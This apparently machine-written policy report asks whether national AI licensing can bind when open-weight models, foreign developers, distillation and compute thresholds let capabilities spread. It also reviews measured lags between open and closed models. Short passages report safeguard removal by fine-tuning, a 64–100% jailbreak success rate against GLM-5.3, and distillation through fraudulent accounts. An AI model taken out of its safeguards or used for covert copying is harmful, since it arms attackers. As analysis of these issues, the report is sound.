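# Can National AI Licensing Work When Models Spread Through Open Weights and Foreign Developers?

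## What is an approval gate, and what would it mean for one to bind?

An approval gate is a rule that forbids training or releasing an AI model until an authority grants permission, in the form of a licence. People who work on AI policy often call this arrangement licensing. Governments already run such gates for new drugs, aircraft and banks, and since 2023 researchers, company executives and legislators have argued over whether the most capable AI models need one too. Much of the argument concerns geography, because a licence is issued by one state, while capable developers work in several and some publish their models for anyone in the world to copy. The US Congress has enacted no licensing law for AI, although the federal government required a licence for two models in June 2026 through an export directive.

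### Closed models and open weights

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without help. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and answers customers' requests over the internet, so it can refuse a request, suspend an account, alter the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and a modest amount of further training can remove the developer's safeguards. Taking the file off the original website does not affect the copies that other people hold.

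Many writers call such models "open source". In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use that term for any model its developer makes freely available online, even with conditions of use attached. Those conditions are also called a "licence", but they are private terms between developer and user, not government permission. They consider open release a public good in many cases, since it lowers the cost of access and lets academics study large models. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest delaying release until safe deployment is feasible, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has a patch.

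### Permission and disclosure

An approval gate can require a developer to obtain a training licence before it trains a model, or a release licence before it makes the model available to others. Anderljung and colleagues compare the release licence with drug approval, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. Training licences have fewer precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register, assess their security and accept inspections. The case for licensing training is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use new models internally, or give them to hired testers, well before any public launch. A training licence might therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment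 before the run begins.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information about a model, its risks or its incidents, but the developer can proceed even if the authority never reads the report. Under an approval gate, the model stays off the market if the authority never answers the licence application.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use a stricter definition in *An FDA for AI?*, reserving the term "approval regulation" for schemes that require a minimum of experiments and make a government licence depend at least partly on those experiments. They doubt that this model, borrowed from the US drug regulator, would transfer easily to AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the risks may spread from one place to another.

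Government testing alone is neither an approval gate nor a disclosure duty. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for more money for AI testing at the Department of Commerce and urged it to reject any requirement of federal approval before a launch, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that asked companies to submit models for up to 30 days of tests before full release, though companies may decline. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as Altman confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders cannot tell what a bad result would have led to.

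### The first licensing proposals

In May 2023, Altman had asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for the opposite. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reproduces his spoken proposal for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), is addressed to "Chairman Blumenthal, Senator Hawley", the two senators who later sponsored a bill together.

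Two months later Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea further. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement. They treated licences as the most severe of those means, suitable only for activities where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also acknowledged that criminals and hostile governments could gain a capability through publication, theft or imitation, and that a strict regime might backfire if it drove companies to countries with lighter rules.

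By May 2025 the industry's attitude had changed. At a Senate hearing on competition with other countries, senators asked Altman how prior government approval would affect the American position in the AI race, and he said it would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also noted the shift, reporting that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave all pressed for a hands-off approach.

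### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill is a useful example because its text is complete and short.

It applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same figure as a possible threshold that perhaps no model then in existence exceeded. Training compute is comparatively easy to observe, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can yield large gains without a matching rise in computation. Some dangerous systems might therefore fall below the threshold. The Secretary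 of Energy may propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start the training run. Covered developers must take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and, on request, give it the materials it needs. These may include the system's code, training data, weights, details of its architecture and training, and the interface or other software that implements it. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means any release, sale or grant of access outside the developer's custody, expressly including open-source release. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million over a full year, with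 no upper limit.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make participation in a testing programme a condition of release. The department would test systems, attack them as a skilled adversary might, and send the developer a report on the risks. Yet no clause lets the Secretary refuse a release because of what the tests found, and none requires the tests to finish before launch or limits how long they may take. As drafted, the bill is therefore a weak gate, because a developer that cooperates can release its model whatever it can do. Biometric Update overstates the text when it writes of "pre-market approvals". A commentator at Chemical Facility Security News (2025) more accurately says that the department gets no formal power of oversight, but that a duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, amounts to a de facto regulatory scheme, which he expects to grow into an active one. The sponsors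 plainly have that in mind, since the bill would require the Secretary to recommend a permanent framework, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Its definition of a developer does not exempt foreign developers, so the wording covers a foreign company that sells a covered model to Americans. But an American cloud company that merely hosts an unmodified foreign open-weight model is arguably not covered, because "deploy" refers only to acts of a covered developer, and hosting is not obviously designing, owning or modifying. No clause deals with copies already in circulation.

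The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by mid-2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September 2026 the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hawley has also introduced a bill under which developers could face civil and criminal penalties if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable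 for Hacking*.

In September 2026 three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, with a right of challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from Reuters, and no text had appeared. In November voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It is less clear what the new majority will do. Democrats have promised investigations, and one Democrat is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that relies on disclosure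 and audits. Their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs there, and Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, keeps his veto. China is among his reasons, and in a post that Solender quotes, he claimed that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Beijing's draft export controls followed in October.

### The objection from leakage

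Even if Congress created an approval gate and every American company obeyed it, opponents could still make the following argument. A licence restrains only those who obey it. What criminals or hostile states can do with a model depends on whether the capability is available, and hardly at all on who supplied it. Controlling nine developers out of ten therefore does not remove nine tenths of the danger, because the tenth can supply everyone, including people inside the licensing country, with a single release of open weights. Firms that obey bear the cost and delay, and their customers move to suppliers the government never examines. The result could be worse than having no rule, because the same capability would be in circulation, less of it would be behind services that watch for misuse, and the regulator would see a shrinking part of the field.

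Parts of this argument are as old as the licensing proposals. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, criticized licensing as a form of non-proliferation that benefits only incumbents. Licensing can be unenforceable against some firms and still harm competition, because it binds others. The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* describes domestic competitors observing the barrier while foreign ones ignore it.

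The objection depends on two dates. Let C be the earliest date on which a covered developer would release some capability if nothing stopped it, and U the earliest date on which a developer outside the regime releases it. Without a gate, the public gets the capability on whichever date comes first. With a gate that refuses every covered developer, the public gets it at U. The gate therefore delays access by max(0, U − C). If a covered firm would have released in January and the first outsider releases in September, the delay is eight months; if the outsider is first, the delay is zero. The share of developers the regime covers does not appear in the formula, so extending the rule to more firms helps only if one of them would otherwise have been the earliest outsider.

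The formula holds U fixed, but a gate could move it in either direction. The formula understates the gate's effect by ignoring that outsiders who learn by imitating released models would probably arrive later if the covered firms held theirs back. It overstates the effect by ignoring firms that move abroad to escape the rule, which would bring U forward. It also treats a closed service and a set of published weights as the same event, although only the closed service can still refuse dangerous requests.

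### Three meanings of "bind"

Disputes over whether a national licence "works" tend to mix up three claims. The most modest is compliance, meaning that covered firms apply, hand over what the authority asks for, and wait. A gate can also bind by causing delay, so that the capability reaches the public later than it would have without the rule and U − C is greater than zero. The third claim is denial, meaning that the capability never reaches the public. Denial requires that no developer outside the regime ever releases it. In practice, either every state with a capable developer would have to enforce the same restriction, or the capability would have to stay too expensive for anyone else to reproduce. This report treats the three claims separately because the same facts can prove one without proving the others. For example, every American firm may comply with a gate that does not delay the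 capability's release.

Sponsors of legislation usually have compliance in mind. Hawley promised that his bill "would guarantee common-sense testing and oversight" of the most advanced systems, and he could keep that promise even if an equivalent model appeared abroad the next day. The more careful advocates mean delay. Anderljung and colleagues' comparison with an embargo on software flaws makes sense only on that reading, since an embargo is meant to end. Critics commonly judge a licence by whether it achieves denial. The comparison with nuclear weapons that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss implies that standard, and a national AI licence easily fails it, but that doesn't settle whether a delay of some months would be worth having. Industry opponents take compliance for granted and complain about it. Altman would have had little reason to call prior approval disastrous for the American position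 if he had expected American companies to ignore it.

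## By what routes does a capability get around a national licence?

A licence delays a capability only until a developer outside the regime has it. A foreign company can train a comparable model. Somebody can publish a model's weights, or a developer can train a weaker model on a licensed model's answers. A capable model can also fall below the compute threshold for licensing. Each route affects training licences and release licences differently, and one developer can combine several.

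### A foreign developer trains its own model

A company abroad can hire researchers, gather data, buy or rent chips and train a model without the licensing state's consent, so under a US training licence, regulators would have no application to refuse. A release licence would have some effect, because the company may want American customers, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of a developer would cover it if it sold to them. But the company can give up those customers and release the model everywhere else.

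*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found more than a dozen Chinese organisations that develop powerful models and release them openly, from start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) to large firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Their main disadvantage is a shortage of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's total. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even so, by Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023.

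Copying ideas helps rivals keep up. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about its training was public. A release licence does little to prevent such copying if the developer announces its results while waiting for approval, because rivals then know that the method works. However, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a rival that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and richer companies also copy from poorer ones.

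Washington can slow foreign training most directly by restricting computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing that overseas data centres sell to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing entirely. Such a rule can delay a foreign developer without requiring the developer itself to apply for a licence.

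### Someone publishes the weights

Downloaded weights run without the developer, so undoing a publication would mean finding every copy, including those on disconnected machines and in other countries, and getting each holder to delete it. Nobody keeps a register of the holders, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has a full picture of where open models have spread. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, raised the same difficulty some years earlier, when the worry was Chinese use of American models. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* says that American developers cannot determine when or how foreign military researchers use weights that run locally.

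Users also turn copies into new models. They train a copy further on a small set of specialised data, or compress it to run on a cheaper machine, then upload the result under a new name for others to modify. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 such derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China commission (USCC) that advises Congress. Any of these may lack the original's safeguards. Developers have also relaxed their terms of use. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 models to research, but it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute its 2025 Qwen3 models.

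A licensing authority can refuse to let a domestic developer publish a model's weights, but it cannot control the copies once they are published. If it discovers a danger after approving a closed model, it can still have the model withdrawn. Approval of an open release is final, so a mistake in testing is permanent. This is a reason to examine open releases more thoroughly than closed ones.

A thief who publishes stolen weights will not apply for a release licence, but a training licence with security conditions makes the theft harder. Neither licence applies to a foreign developer that publishes weights from its own country.

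American decisions about releasing models once had more effect on Chinese developers. Many Chinese companies built their early models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, so they would have lost a starting point if the United States had refused to let Meta publish it. By December 2025, five Chinese developers had 22 releases ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers and vote. Companies can game such rankings, as Meinhardt and colleagues warn, but Chinese developers clearly no longer depend on American weights.

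### A developer trains on a licensed model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy part of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights. The developer opens accounts, sends the model a large number of questions, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, or mark the student's attempts so that the student learns by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions. The dispute is over copying without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

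In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models' capabilities through over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It cited IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and, for MiniMax, timing that matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had improperly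 used ChatGPT's answers and had adapted when OpenAI tried to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

The accusations grew over the year. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, to help develop its new Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two models launched so close together. Moonshot said K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas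 de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The same month three US security agencies alleged that distillation was "the core — not merely a supplement" of six Chinese developers' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Outsiders can confirm much less than this. The nearest thing to independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using them to make 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to generate training material in other languages. The review shows that Chinese universities and companies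 have openly acknowledged training on American outputs, but it does not establish covert copying on the scale that Anthropic alleges. That allegation rests largely on logs that the company describes but does not reproduce. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a copier learned, because Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers the answers.

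Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, data and model design. Epoch AI's analysis falls between these views. Epoch AI found weak evidence that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but doubts that the saving is as large as tenfold. The saving is greatest for narrow skills and smaller across a broad range of tasks. Distillation also cannot fully replace learning by trial and error, which itself needs a lot of compute.

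American companies tightened their defences against distillation during 2026, which gives a rough test of these estimates. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the better safeguards, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The new limits on computing came in the same weeks, so the causes are hard to separate, and Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered an explanation in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), saying that blocking distillation mainly affects the refinement of existing models for interim releases, while limits on computing affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

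Distillation gets around a training licence because the copier trains outside the licensing country. Refusing a release licence does prevent distillation, because the copier needs access to the model's answers. In terms of the two dates defined earlier, if outsiders can obtain a capability only by distillation, and copying takes them d months, then U = C + d. If the authority holds the covered model back by g months, the outsiders' date also moves back by g months, and the public waits the full g months. If outsiders can build the capability unaided, holding the model back does not change U. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that most real cases lie somewhere between these two.

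The authority's position is weaker because conditions that keep a closed model away from foreign users depend on the same account checks that the resellers evaded, and because models already on the market remain available to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu first targeted Fable's hacking skills, then moved to the older Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences too difficult.

A bill before Congress, Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly copy American models. The government would also have to consider sanctions under emergency economic powers or through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may supply only with a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, 何 (2026) reported in July in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The same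 article relays two criticisms. The bill's definition of improper copying relies on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, and its public list of offenders might rest on companies' accusations without independent proof. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A second, bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on defending against distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Sanctions could make copying riskier, but they would come after the copier had collected the original model's answers, and they could not remove what a published student model had already learned from them.

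### The model falls under the threshold

This route needs no foreign developer at all. A rule that starts at 10^26 operations misses any model that took fewer, including one that an American company trained in California. Three developments make such models more capable over time. They are easier to follow with a standard approximation for the compute needed to train a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T

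N is the number of parameters used to process each token (a word or part of one), and T is the number of tokens in the training data.

Better data and training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a capability can fall below a licensing threshold over time. Suppose a licence is required above 10^26 operations, a capability takes 4 × 10^26 today, and efficiency doubles every year. After two years the capability takes 10^26, and soon afterwards anyone can reach it without a licence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how rising efficiency gives more developers access to any given level of ability, while also letting the largest spenders go further with the same money. A fixed threshold can therefore continue to cover the richest companies' newest models while older dangerous capabilities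 fall below it. Epoch AI's figures roughly illustrate the saving. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for o1, a figure it calls speculative.

Post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run, can add a great deal of ability with very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that data would take 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9, or about 8 × 10^20 operations, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. After distillation, the student, an existing Qwen model, scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. Even a rule that also counted the student's original training would leave out the much larger amount of compute used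 to train R1.

Sparse designs reduce the computation needed for training by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and need a licence if every parameter processed every token. If only 50 billion parameters were active for each token, training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth as many. The sparse model would be weaker than the full one, but considerably stronger than an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that developers short of compute often choose this design, so counting operations makes their models look weaker than they are.

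An American rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss every Chinese model released by 20 October 2026, even if American law applied worldwide. ChinaTalk reports that none was estimated to have crossed that threshold and that the largest stood at roughly 2 × 10^25. The largest known training run anywhere, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, or 25 times as much, according to Epoch AI. These figures are outside estimates. Compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest Chinese models would reach the threshold in a year, although chip controls may slow them.

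Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch the largest Chinese models today, but it would still miss DeepSeek-R1 and would bring in more American companies. A training licence has little alternative to a threshold like this, because the authority must decide before there is a model to test. A release licence applies to a finished model, so legislators can make it depend on test results. China's draft controls take a mixed approach, adding the number of parameters and a place among the world's leading models as separate triggers.

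Moonshot's Kimi K3 combined several routes. A foreign company trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations and published the weights, and the White House says distillation from an American model helped. The table shows how well each type of licence works against each route.

| Route | Training licence | Release licence |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer trains its own model | Fails, because the developer never has to apply | Can restrict sales in the licensing country; fails elsewhere |
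| Someone publishes the weights | Can prevent a domestic model or make theft harder; fails against existing copies and foreign publishers | Can stop a domestic developer before publication; fails permanently afterwards, and fails against thieves and foreign publishers |
| A developer distils a licensed model | Fails, because the copier trains abroad | Fails once the authority allows release; a refusal closes the route for that model |
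| The model falls under the compute threshold | Fails | Fails if compute is the trigger; can hold if test results are |

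## How soon do downloadable models match a withheld one?

How long a licence can delay a capability depends on how fast outsiders follow. Several organisations have measured the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Independent estimates for 2026 mostly range from four to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and how the lag is calculated.

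### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers compare models from different dates by testing them on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers) and combining each model's results into one number. They then plot one line for the best closed model available at each date and another for the best open-weight model. The vertical distance between the lines is how far closed models are ahead on a given date. The horizontal distance is the lag, or how many months ago the best closed model scored what the best open-weight model scores now.

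The top scores of open and closed models both rise in steps, so the lag between them can be measured in more than one way. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it appeared in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. On those three scores, Kimi K2.6 came eight months after the closed model it matched, but only five months after closed models passed its level. A government that had withheld GPT-5 would care about the eight-month lag, though some published estimates use a method closer to the five-month one.

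Researchers can measure the full length of a gap only after an open-weight model has closed it, so nobody yet knows how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its index combines results from many benchmarks into one score of general ability. For each score that both groups had reached, Epoch AI measured how many months later open-weight models reached it, then averaged those gaps. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

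The gap between open and closed models has sometimes vanished. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. American open-weight models like Llama probably help explain why the average gap is shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023.

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using a different count. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and accepted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of them. That rule is lenient, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's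 score to be higher outright, the average grew to six months. The gap in index scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Counting day by day shortens the measured lag a little further. Suppose closed developers make one advance each month, and open-weight developers match each one exactly four months later. On an average day, the oldest unmatched advance is three and a half months old, so the method would give a lag of 3.5 months instead of four.

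The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because the two figures were counted differently and four months lies within the earlier estimate's interval.

Downloadable models can lag further behind on a single skill than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. A withheld capability would probably reach people who can rent large servers first, and people with only a home computer some months later.

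### Hacking ability

Much of the 2026 argument about withholding models concerns hacking, and testers have measured the lag in that area several times. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July. It found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

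AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 called for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

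For the longer test, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading model for hacking even in its own time. AISI gives this test less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The test also does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

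The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models on other providers' machines, so real costs may differ.

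The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI also used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must write programs that take advantage of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

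Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real case of withholding. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). On 29 September, after Zhipu had published the weights, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

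Their claim needs some care because they work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and the five months they mention run to the date of their post, not to GLM-5.3's launch. They describe a similar kind of ability, building complete exploits without human help, which is a weaker claim than equal performance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. If that count starts from the August launch, it reaches back to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, which would mean open-weight developers had still not fully matched the withheld model.

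However, an open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the withheld one. Software makers often publish a security fix in their code some time before it reaches users. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Public tests understate the gap

DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. It lagged by five months on AISI's short hacking tasks and by more than seven on the simulated network. CAISI used its own test suite and placed the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

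CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where it is called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties that best explained the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving any given task as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

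The difference was largest on tests that developers could not easily study in advance. On the public science test GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. They scored 44% and 60% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and 46% and 63% on a restricted set of abstract puzzles. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

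One explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to well-known public tests, or that some answers end up in the training data. Epoch AI considers the tuning plausible and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. Many public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's table, every model scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap.

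Independent researchers informally compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests therefore understated the gap by nearly half. However, some scores came from the developers themselves, and some of the "private" tests were only partly private. Two other problems may have exaggerated the gap on private tests, so eight to ten months may be too long. Outside companies often host the open-weight models for private testing, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private mathematics tests, which may have inflated closed models' scores.

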